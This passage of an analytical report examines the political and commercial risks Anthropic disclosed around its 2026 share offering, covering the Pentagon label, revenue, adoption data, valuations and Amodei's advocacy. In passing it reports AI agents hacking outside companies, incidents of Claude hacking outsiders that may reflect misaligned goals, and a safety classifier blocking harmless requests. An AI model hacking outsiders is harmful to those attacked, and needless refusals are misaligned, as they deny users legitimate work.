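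### Revenue before and after the break

Anthropic's sales grew rapidly in the months around the dispute. Until the S-1 came out, most public figures were for annualized revenue, which Anthropic calculates by multiplying its revenue from the previous 28 days by 13, according to *31 June 2026* (Evans, 2026). Annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May. These figures are before Anthropic pays its cloud partners, so they look better than OpenAI's, which are after such payments.

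The prospectus gives firmer revenue figures of about $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and about $17 billion for the third quarter. These are consistent with the nine-month total of $33.2 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

Mowshowitz put third-quarter growth at 45%, which implies revenue of roughly $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first. Sales therefore more than doubled in the first full quarter after the Pentagon's label, but the label may still have reduced them. If it had cost Anthropic 5% of its second-quarter sales, revenue would otherwise have been about $12.2 billion, a difference that would be hard to notice amid such steep growth.

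### Government contracts and everyone else

Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's report on the draft prospectus. That figure is plausible, since the Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, or about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in February.

The figure may leave out some sales that depend on the government, because the military used Claude partly through other companies' platforms and Anthropic may count that revenue as commercial. It also leaves out future sales. A supplier that gets into the military's systems early could sell far more to it later, and the Pentagon has since moved its work to Anthropic's competitors.

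Even so, the direct loss is small, as a simple calculation with the half-year revenue shows:

- **Losing every agency contract.** Agencies account for less than 1% of $16.3 billion, so this would cost less than $163 million.
- **Losing 5% of all other revenue.** The rest is at least $16.14 billion, and 5% of that is about $807 million.

The 5% is only an illustration, and no source estimates that Anthropic has lost or will lose that share. The calculation also assumes that the agencies' share in the first half of 2026 matched the annual figure. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on either assumption, since losing just over 1% of the other revenue would cost Anthropic as much as losing all the agency contracts.

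A boycott limited to the military would barely affect Anthropic's accounts. If it also drove away just 5% of commercial revenue, the damage would be about five times as large, which explains why the filing emphasizes commercial customers and partners so heavily.

Anthropic would also struggle to cut its costs as quickly as it lost revenue. It has committed to spend $900.9 billion on infrastructure, according to EconoTimes, and it has to pay for much of that even if demand falls. A sudden loss of revenue could therefore reduce profits by nearly the same amount, at least until the company found other buyers for the computing power.

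### What customers did

The most specific evidence of lost business comes from Anthropic's own lawyer, Michael Mongan, who told the California judge in March that more than 100 customers had expressed concern about continuing to work with the company. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Sees Clients Step Back Following Government Ban*, which cites Bloomberg, lists his examples. A financial services firm had halted talks over a $50 million contract. A pharmaceutical company wanted to shorten its contract by 10 months. A financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract and "explicitly tied" the cut to the dispute.

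These were a lawyer's statements to a judge, not sworn testimony. Anthropic had to show serious harm to get the emergency order it was asking for, so Mongan would naturally have picked striking cases. Still, his statements are much more specific than Amodei's assurance earlier that month that the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

Mongan also said that Anthropic's chief financial officer expected the government's actions to reduce 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. That range is too wide to be of much use. The two deals with dollar figures add up to $55 million, about a third of 1% of revenue in the first half of the year, so losses in the billions would require many more customers to leave or never sign.

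Anthropic's growth has also made the estimated loss smaller relative to its revenue. A loss of $2 billion would have been a seventh of annual revenue at February's pace, but it is 6% of what the company took in over the first nine months of the year. That is reassuring if the loss is limited to a fixed set of contracts, but if nervous customers make up a fixed share of the market, the loss grows with the business.

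Customers had little reason to think the trouble was over. At the same hearing, Mongan asked the government to promise not to retaliate further before the judge heard the case. Justice Department lawyer James Harlow said he was "not prepared to offer any commitments on that issue", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

Some very large companies were not worried about the designation. Fortune reported in March that Microsoft's lawyers had studied it and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. This mattered a lot because Microsoft sells Claude as well as buying it.

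The defense contractor Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single AI supplier. A customer in that position can easily drop Claude. *Anthropic-Pentagon Rift Signals a Sovereign AI Reckoning* (2026), from the research firm Gartner, recommended that companies build resilience into their contracts and operations as AI suppliers come under political scrutiny. A customer that follows this advice might keep Claude but shift some of its spending from Anthropic to a second supplier.

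### Ramp's adoption data

Ramp can see which AI companies its business customers pay, by card or by invoice. It counts a business as having adopted Anthropic in any month in which the business paid the company anything. The table shows the share of businesses that did so in the months for which Ramp's reports give a clear figure.

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Change from previous month | The dispute at the time |
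|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | +2.8 points | Contract talks continue |
| February | 24.4% | +4.9 points | Trump and Hegseth act on the 27th |
| March | 30.6% | +6.3 points | Formal label, then a court order blocking it |
| April | 34.4% | +3.8 points | Appeals court leaves the second designation in force |
| August | 43.8% | +0.3 points | California judgment for Anthropic |
| October | 44.8% | +1.1 points | Public S-1 |

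Kharazian concluded in *What drives AI adoption?*, Ramp's report on March, that "businesses shrugged it off", which weakened the credibility of the government's threat. A month later, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* showed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI for the first time, by 34.4% to 32.3%. Kharazian named three threats to that lead, all commercial. Anthropic earned more when customers used expensive models they didn't need, its service had suffered outages and usage limits, and a model update had made some tasks more expensive.

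The data comes from actual payments, so it is better than a survey, where people might exaggerate. But Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) found that 50.4% of them paid for AI in March, compared with the US government's estimate of 18.9% for all businesses. The sample also grew from more than 50,000 businesses in May (VentureBeat, 2026) to more than 85,000 by October (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). The new businesses could account for part of the change in Ramp's figures from spring to fall.

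The adoption rate has a bigger problem, which is that it counts customers rather than dollars. A two-person startup with one subscription counts as much as a bank that spends millions. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. The adoption rate could therefore rise while revenue fell if hundreds of small companies signed up and one large customer left.

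However, Kharazian describes that top 1% as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Few of them are likely to depend on Pentagon contracts, which is some comfort to Anthropic. But large defense contractors and other companies with the most to fear from the label probably make up little of Ramp's sample, so the data is least reliable for the customers among whom the label should do the most damage.

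### Whether the conflict helped

The case that the conflict helped Anthropic rests mainly on timing. Adoption grew faster in March than in any earlier month. Consumers had reacted even sooner. On 2 March, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported Claude's rise past ChatGPT, at a time when some users were boycotting OpenAI over its own Pentagon contract.

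A plausible reason this would spread to businesses is that Anthropic had become "cool", as Kharazian suggested in Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* He noted that OpenAI's coding product, Codex, was cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Code and about as good, yet Anthropic couldn't keep up with demand. The singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz had both publicly taken up Claude after the backlash against OpenAI's deal.

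But the growth started too early for the label to have caused most of it. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, adoption had already risen from 16.7% to 19.5% in January. It rose another 4.9 points in February, though Trump and Hegseth didn't act until the second-to-last day of that month. The March gain of 6.3 points looks like a continuation of growth that was already speeding up. OpenAI's record fall of 1.5 points also came in February, before a boycott could have had much effect on that month's payments.

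The optimists also tend to treat Anthropic's refusal and the government's designation as one thing. People who admired Anthropic for turning down the Pentagon could have done so without the designation, and the App Store boycott was about what OpenAI had signed. The distinction matters to investors because the risk factor is about what the government does to the company. The refusal may have won customers while the designation drove others away, and Ramp's figures would show only the net effect.

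Kharazian's June prediction gives a rough test of the "aura" theory. If a government ban made a model more attractive, Fable 5 should have sold very well when it came back. Instead, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, his report on August, described "mediocre adoption of Fable 5". Its price, the new classifier that blocked some harmless requests, or other factors may have reduced adoption, but the notoriety was evidently not enough to offset them.

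A shortage of computing power may also have hidden some of the harm. In early spring Anthropic was turning business away because it couldn't serve everyone, so when a customer worried about the conflict left, another was probably waiting to use the same capacity. Customers who leave over politics may be harder to replace now than in March. Kharazian found that business spending on Anthropic's models grew by 0.5% in October, compared with 2.1% for OpenAI.

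A better test would compare defense contractors with similar companies that have no Pentagon work, before and after the label. Nobody seems to have published one. The adoption data supports, at most, the conclusion that the label did not stop Anthropic's growth, though it may have helped or hurt a little.

### What the June shutdown cost

There is no public figure for what Anthropic lost when export controls forced it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. TechCrunch noted that Ramp's data was not detailed enough to show the loss. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration among cybersecurity and technology companies, some of which use such models to find flaws in their software. Anthropic had been planning to let more businesses use the more powerful model.

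Revenue figures give a rough upper limit on the loss. At May's pace, Anthropic took in about $129 million a day from all its models, or $2.3 billion over the 18 days of the controls. Most of that revenue continued, because the older models still worked and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. The immediate loss was probably a small fraction of the $2.3 billion, plus whatever new business a successful launch would have brought in.

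Sales also kept growing afterwards. Annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to roughly $65 billion in July, based on Rolfes's statement that a $2 trillion valuation would be about 31 times the July figure. Growth then slowed, but Mowshowitz blamed other things, such as models that users disliked, strong competition from OpenAI and problems with Fable's data retention. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in summer.

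A wider order could cost Anthropic much more. In October, the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of the business spending that Kharazian tracked. If the share is similar for Anthropic alone, a ban on all its most advanced models would stop nearly $130 million of sales a day at the third quarter's pace. Two days of that ban would cost more than losing all the agency contracts for six months, assuming no customers switched to Anthropic's cheaper models. Some would switch, but others would go to OpenAI and might stay there.

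The June order hit two models that customers had hardly begun to use. The pessimists' strongest argument is that an order against a model companies had built into their daily work would be more disruptive, and that large customers might start preparing for one before it happened.

### How investors valued the risk

Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly until 19 November, so there was no stock price to show how investors reacted to Hegseth's post, the export controls or the court rulings. Their views before then have to be inferred from the valuations at which the company raised money, which the table compares with annualized revenue. For the share offering, the table uses the $1.5 trillion valuation in Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) and four times third-quarter revenue.

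| Date in 2026 | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, before the break | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May, after the label | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November, after the export controls and the appeals ruling | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |

Investors valued the company at two and a half times as much in May as in February, even with the label in place. They paid somewhat less for each dollar of revenue, which could reflect political worries, but this ratio often falls as a company grows and has less room to multiply its sales.

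The ratio barely changed between May and November, even though the government had shut down a model, a court had upheld the Pentagon's label and growth had slowed. If investors had become much more afraid of Washington, the ratio would probably have fallen. This is only weak evidence that they hadn't, because many other things also changed, including the general mood about AI.

Mowshowitz calculated from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4% on the news of its third-quarter revenue. He thought the fall was that small because people already knew the company had been through a difficult period. No comparable calculation seems to be available for the main dates in the political conflict, so there is no direct market estimate of what those events cost the company.

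SpaceX shows that share prices can react to an AI company's politics. Its stock fell after the Democrats won the November midterms, and Kharazian attributed the fall to Elon Musk's relationship with the Trump administration. He thought investors had overreacted, because he saw no sign that businesses would stop buying the company's AI. Anthropic's position is roughly the reverse, so a weaker administration might help it, but its shares were not yet trading on election day.

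The first day of trading doesn't reveal much about how investors priced the conflict either. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 and fell to around $97 within half an hour, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3%. If investors had valued the company 1% lower because of the Pentagon conflict, the difference would be $15 billion, far more than any published estimate of lost sales, but nobody could detect it in a stock that fell about 13% in 30 minutes.

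## Anthropic's political advocacy and Dario Amodei's reputation

Some of Anthropic's political risk comes from its own actions. It lobbies for AI laws and gives money to political groups, and its chief executive publishes long essays about the dangers of the technology it sells. The company told investors it will probably keep doing this. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's admission that the rules it wants could "slow our growth relative to competitors".

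### The bills Anthropic backed and opposed

In 2024 California legislators proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety plans and held them liable for catastrophic harm. Lansing says Anthropic publicly opposed the bill, which was true in July. The company objected to a new state agency and to penalties for developers whose models had not yet harmed anyone. Legislators then amended the bill. In August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but Newsom vetoed it.

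A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Lansing calls it far weaker than SB 1047. In an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than legislators passed, at a time when supporting AI regulation was "politically perilous" for the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

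Amodei opposed a Republican plan in 2025 to ban state AI laws for ten years. He called it "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. He wanted a federal transparency law, which he said could replace the state laws. In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

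Anthropic eventually drafted its own federal bill, and Politico reported on 16 October that the company's representatives had been quietly promoting it in Congress. According to Lansing, the bill would let the government block the release of a model if there was an imminent risk that it would kill "more than 50 people". Mowshowitz described the leaked draft as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Calvin suspected that Anthropic wanted to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems, and he thought the bill would also make it extremely hard for federal officials to block one.

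Shareholders might like that last provision. In June, the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market with a letter about one jailbreak. If officials had needed to show an imminent risk to more than 50 lives, they would probably have failed. The bill would therefore protect Anthropic from the administration as well as from state legislatures, unless officials used export law again.

### Money for the midterms

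On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation. The group is led by two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson. Its allied super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, back candidates from both parties. One of these PACs spent about $450,000 supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Anthropic may have given more before the November election.

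Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against state AI laws, already opposed Bores. It had raised $125 million in 2025, much of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic's gift was about a sixth of that total.

Lansing counts the election spending among Anthropic's "power moves" and argues that the company wants to keep control of AI regulation. Concern about any company that helps choose its own regulators is reasonable, but it is at least as reasonable about the donors behind Leading the Future. When Anthropic announced the gift, it said that vast resources were already going to the other side and that it did not want to stand by.

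The $20 million gift hardly matters to shareholders as an expense, since Anthropic took in that much roughly every three hours in the third quarter. But it could lead officials who already found Anthropic a difficult supplier to see the company as a political opponent too. Anthropic announced the gift 15 days before Trump and Hegseth acted, though there is no sign that it influenced them.

### The charge of self-serving fear

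David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a rush of state laws that was hurting startups. Regulatory capture means companies bend regulation to their own benefit. On this theory, Anthropic frightens the public, legislators respond with expensive rules, and small competitors cannot afford to comply.

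In September 2026, after leaving the job, Sacks argued instead that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman could control the pace of AI themselves, without a regulatory framework (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). Trump was also suspicious, asking in a burst of social media posts why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*).

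Later that month a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with charitable money, and many of its members worry about AI. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the memo's author was a Trump political adviser who did not work for the White House. The adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families". The adviser also named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network. Amodei says he is not a member, and his sister told Wired in 2025 that she does not identify with the term.

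Sacks's first accusation, that Anthropic cynically exaggerates danger for profit, is hard to reconcile with the memo, which described true believers who care more about hypothetical future people than about living Americans. Any evidence that Amodei means what he says supports the memo's description and weakens the charge of regulatory capture.

Amodei replied to Sacks in 2025 that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. This answers most of the complaint about small competitors, at least for that law. Amodei gave Calvin a list of things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model, refusing to sell to Chinese companies, and the clash with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agreed that these had been costly, but thought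 other considerations had compelled Anthropic to act in several cases.

Anthropic also warned in the S-1 that regulators had used its safety disclosures as a reason to scrutinize it more closely than less open competitors. If Anthropic's safety warnings are meant to win favorable treatment, they have not worked very well so far.

The leaked bill is better evidence of self-interest. It would override state laws and limit what federal officials can block, which would help every large developer, including Anthropic. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the bill better. More generally, he argues that Anthropic has to stay at the front of the industry to raise everyone's standards, which he calls a "race to the top". He may be sincere, but his argument allows almost anything good for Anthropic's business to count as good for safety.

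### Amodei as a risk factor

Nolan's headline about the risks in the S-1 included Amodei's reputation alongside human extinction and the Pentagon. An ordinary key-person warning is about the risk that a chief executive will resign, fall ill or die and be hard to replace. Damage to Amodei's reputation could hurt Anthropic even while he remains in the job, and an essay or a leaked message could cause it as easily as a bad business decision.

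This risk overlaps with the filing's political warnings, which also cover executives' public statements. Anthropic wrote that its executives might continue to express views on AI policy and "related social or political issues". SpaceX similarly warned investors that Elon Musk's statements could help or hurt the company, even when they were not about it.

Anthropic also faces ordinary key-person risk. It spent $2.75 million on Amodei's security in 2025 and $1.29 million on his sister's, according to *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026). This is modest for the industry. Meta spent about $22.5 million protecting Mark Zuckerberg that year. In August 2026, a Claude user claimed in a chat that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights", though he later told a newspaper he had been joking.

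### The leaked memo and the September post

Amodei made his most damaging remarks about the administration in a memo to staff, written as the Pentagon talks collapsed. The memo leaked, and The Information reported on it on 4 March. According to Semafor, Amodei railed against OpenAI and called Trump a petty dictator. Other outlets quoted a slightly different line, in which he wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". On 5 March he apologized for the tone and said the memo did not reflect his considered views.

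Semafor's sources said the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute, but the memo infuriated officials and encouraged them to go through with the supply-chain designation. Hegseth had made the formal determination on 3 March, the day before the leak, which does not quite fit this account. The memo could still have ended the chance of a quick retreat, since officials would have had to back down just after the press had reported Amodei's insults.

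That spring, the press exclusive *Anthropic backers fret over AI giant's volatile CEO Dario Amodei* reported that the memo and Amodei's public attacks had alarmed some shareholders. In April an opinion writer in The Washington Times (2026) compared him to Elizabeth Holmes, Travis Kalanick and Adam Neumann, and wrote that a chief executive in any other industry would have lost his job. The comparison with Holmes is unfair, because a jury convicted her of defrauding investors over a product that did not work. Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May despite Amodei's behavior.

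Over the weekend of 12–13 September, Amodei led a call to slow down AI development, after several episodes in which AI agents had hacked outside companies. Altman and Musk agreed with him. On Monday Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that Amodei was "now pretending" to be a "perfect little angel".

Another line that Scribner quotes from Trump matters more to investors than the insult: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Trump may only have meant that Congress did not need to pass new laws. But the line could also be read as a threat, and he had already ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude.

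Less than two weeks later, on Sunday 27 September, Trump had dinner with Amodei. Constantin (2026) noted in *Let's go and let's win* that Trump had used the title's words to sum up his position on AI only hours before. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that, months earlier, White House staff had advised against a meeting because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. The two men reportedly discussed AI regulation, and Amodei then attended Trump's summit of AI executives. The Pentagon's label stayed in place. Trump's insults evidently don't rule out a meeting, but a friendly dinner may be a poor guide to what his government will do.

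### Slowing the frontier

Amodei's call for a slowdown also mattered to the business, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals. In the S-1, Anthropic asked for industry-wide standards to stop AI capabilities from advancing faster than safety practices. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the company would not slow down on its own.

On 30 November, ten days after the share sale closed, Amodei published a sequel to his September essay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights better and improve its alignment, which means how reliably a model pursues the goals its developers intend. No incident had prompted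 the delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

He also wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause could cost shareholders more than the training delay if it holds back models that are otherwise ready to sell.

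*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the proposals for Congress in Amodei's essay. Amodei wants companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. He also wants a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own improvement completely.

Some safety advocates were disappointed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wanted AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei had rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

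The delay is still evidence against the theory that Amodei's warnings are just marketing. Sacks had said that Amodei could slow down without a law, and to a small extent he now has, at his own company's expense. The delay also gives investors a reason to take his essays more seriously as business news, because the slowdown, a policy proposal in September, had changed Anthropic's training schedule by the end of November.

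### Whether a quieter chief executive would lower the risk

Anthropic could try to separate Amodei from its politics by having other people speak for it. This might help, because some of the hostility is clearly personal. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also called for a slowdown, but Trump's allies picked Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". One source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that he was "the embodiment of an ideology".

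The company has already tried a version of this by having Tom Brown handle more of its dealings with the White House. Relations with the Commerce Department later improved, but relations with the Pentagon did not. Anthropic had also made promises to Commerce about security, so Brown may not deserve much of the credit.

Replacing Amodei as spokesman would not remove the other complaints. Curi and Caputo reported that White House officials and their allies thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats and Biden-era liberals. The attack on Amodei's supposed ties to effective altruism extended to his sister and her husband. The Pentagon objected to two limits in a contract, and Hegseth would find them just as unacceptable if someone else defended them.

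Outside shareholders could not force a separation, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust control the company. Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would take control only after enough founders had left. Anthropic warned investors that its structure may make it hard for them to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

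The founders' control comes from their special share, so it does not depend on keeping their money in the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, although The Next Web's *Anthropic spent $2.75m guarding Dario Amodei, four times his salary* (2026) points out that the pledge is not legally binding. The same article says that Amodei may vote shares that other people give to two charity funds. He controls the special share jointly with six co-founders, who could in principle turn against him, but one is his sister and there is no sign that the others want to.

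Silence would also have drawbacks. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* argued that most of the company's fights with the White House had strengthened its reputation among the engineers it wants to hire. Refusing the Pentagon's terms may have won it some customers too. If Amodei suddenly stopped talking about the dangers of AI, employees who had joined because of his views might wonder whether he had ever meant them.

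Amodei seems to see it that way too. Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati of The Information reported that a director once suggested a charm offensive about the benefits of AI, such as new drugs. Amodei refused, saying that other companies had done that and "the stakes here are more existential".

But this credibility is not secure. Anthropic had to walk back a letter to Congress in which it blamed incidents of Claude hacking outsiders on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. This and the leaked bill gave safety-minded critics a reason to doubt the company just as Trump's allies were attacking it for caring too much about safety.

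If Amodei spoke out less, the political risk would probably fall only a little, and full silence might do more harm through lost staff than good in Washington. More restraint in how he talks about Trump and competitors would work better. The March memo angered the government and frightened some investors without benefiting Anthropic, and Amodei could have defended the same two limits without mentioning dictators.

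### What the midterms changed

Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will have more power to hold hearings on the Pentagon's label and the June export controls, and to demand documents about them. This could discourage officials from acting against Anthropic without a good explanation.

The election left the federal agencies under Trump, who appoints the heads of the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. He can also veto bills, and his term lasts until January 2029. The election result did not settle any of the federal matters listed in the S-1, and it may not settle the court case.

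Anthropic's proposals may have a slightly better chance in the new Congress, since Democrats have generally been more willing to regulate AI. But Democrats may object to overriding state laws, especially California's. Overriding state laws was the part of the leaked bill that most troubled its critics. Anthropic's $20 million probably had little to do with the Democrats' victory, because it is a small sum in a national election and the group that received it also supported Republicans.

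Attacks on Amodei may become less frequent for a while. Curi and Caputo reported that Trump's allies saw him as an easy foil during the midterm campaign, and those allies no longer have that reason to talk about him. But Amodei has meanwhile published a new essay that they could object to.

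## How outlets reported the warnings, and whether the warnings inform investors

Few investors read 94 pages of risk factors, so most probably learned about Anthropic's political warnings from the news. Journalists could quote only a few lines, and they chose different ones. The table covers six outlets whose quotations are easy to trace. Reuters published its story on 2 October, and the other five published theirs on 26 October.

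| Outlet | What it emphasized | Source of its quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Damage to ties with customers and partners | The unpublished prospectus |
| Axios | Political backlash, and Anthropic's plan to keep speaking out | The public S-1 |
| Politico | Criticism from politicians, and what could follow from it | The public S-1 |
| The Next Web (Stanciuc) | Anthropic as a political target because of its views on AI safety | Politico and Axios |
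| Political Wire | "Trump backlash" | Axios |
| Fortune (Nolan) | Five risks, starting with rogue AI, then the Pentagon and nationalization | The public S-1 |

The Next Web and Political Wire added little of their own. The Next Web's Stanciuc took one key passage from Owen Dahlkamp and Sam Sutton of Politico and another from Maria Curi of Axios, and credited both. Political Wire reprinted a few of Axios' sentences under its own headline. This is normal practice, but it makes the political warnings look more closely examined than they were. Someone who read Axios, The Next Web and Political Wire relied mostly on the lines Curi chose.

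Newspapers that carried the Reuters story gave different impressions of it. Business Standard's version plainly described what the government had done and what Anthropic feared might happen next. Deccan Chronicle put a line under the headline saying that companies "routinely warn" about policy changes, which made the same warning sound ordinary.

Reporters also linked the phrase "significant reputational harm" to different events. In Reuters' account of the draft, it followed a mention of the June export controls and the chance of similar actions. Nolan linked it to the court fight with the Pentagon. Anthropic may have used the phrase twice or meant it to cover both. The difference matters to investors because a court win against the Pentagon would not prevent new export controls.

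Some of the most dramatic coverage was mainly about risks other than the conflict with the government. Nolan called the warnings "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company going public, but the strangest ones were about AI that acts on its own. The Axios article that compared word counts, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), did not mention Trump or the Pentagon.

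Other outlets gave politics about the same weight as business. Semafor's *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) put politics between the voting structure and the finances. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026), an AFP story, introduced the risks as ranging from the conflict with the administration to AI systems acting on their own.

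Almazora, writing for financial advisers, led with the Federal Trade Commission inquiry and Anthropic's possible liability for what its AI agents do. That choice suits readers who may use Claude at work as well as recommend the shares. Law360, which lawyers read, expected the filing to set the stage for other AI companies' offerings.

Engadget went furthest beyond the filing. Bonifacic predicted in his headline that Anthropic's political problem would get worse before it got better, whereas Anthropic had told investors only that this might happen. The prediction could still come true, but the midterms a week later probably made it less likely.

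### Trump in the headlines

Political Wire and Semafor put Trump's name in their headlines, although Anthropic's political warnings did not name him. Stanciuc was more careful, mentioning Trump just below the headline and saying in the same sentence that Anthropic had not named him.

The headlines correctly identify who is involved. According to Reuters, Anthropic wrote in the draft that in February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic may have changed the wording before the public filing, but the draft was clearly referring to President Trump.

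They are less fair about how long the risk might last. An investor who reads "Trump risk" may assume it will end when Trump leaves office, but the next administration will have the same powers over suppliers and exports. Anthropic's phrase, "political backlash", is vaguer but covers more of the risk.

### Routine, frank or empty

Commentators disagree about what such warnings are worth, partly because they were talking about different parts of the filing.

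Reuters argued that the warnings are routine, comparing Anthropic's with those that government contractors usually give. Mowshowitz and SEC chair Paul Atkins have made similar complaints about risk factors in general.

Mills took the opposite view, calling the filing "an unusually candid warning", but she was praising Anthropic's admissions about technology that may become harder to control. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* was about the public's fear of AI. It reported that the company's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, had been taking questions from possible investors in San Francisco before the prospectus came out. Neither article praised Anthropic's disclosures about the Pentagon, so Reuters and Mills could both be right.

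Nolan's position was in between. She found the warnings extraordinary but not surprising, since Amodei had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. A company can more easily be frank about something its chief executive has said in public for years. The Pentagon dispute was also easier to be frank about, because it had been in the news for eight months. The frankest part of the political warnings is probably Anthropic's admission that its own advocacy adds to the risk and will continue.

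The harshest critics thought the warnings committed Anthropic to nothing or left out what mattered most. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) parodied an AI company's risk factors. The imaginary company admits that it alternates between contempt and groveling towards its regulators and says it may not survive beyond 2027 if it continues, but it does not offer to stop. In the warning about its advocacy, Anthropic likewise describes its conduct, lists the possible damage and expects to carry on.

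Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic had said little about the risks to everyone else. He wanted AI companies to publish a second prospectus covering those risks. This is in effect a complaint about the law, which requires a company to explain how it might lose its shareholders' money but not to give a full account of how it might harm other people.

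The critics are right that a risk factor is not a promise to avoid the danger it describes. Shareholders cannot sue Anthropic just because one of the listed dangers happens, but they can sue if the description was false or misleading, and this affects how companies write these sections.

### Liability for a misleading prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of newly issued shares sue over the registration statement. They must show that it misstated a material fact, or left out one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The test applies to the text on the day it took effect, which Anthropic gives as 18 November, so a mistake in the October version does not matter if the company had corrected it by then.

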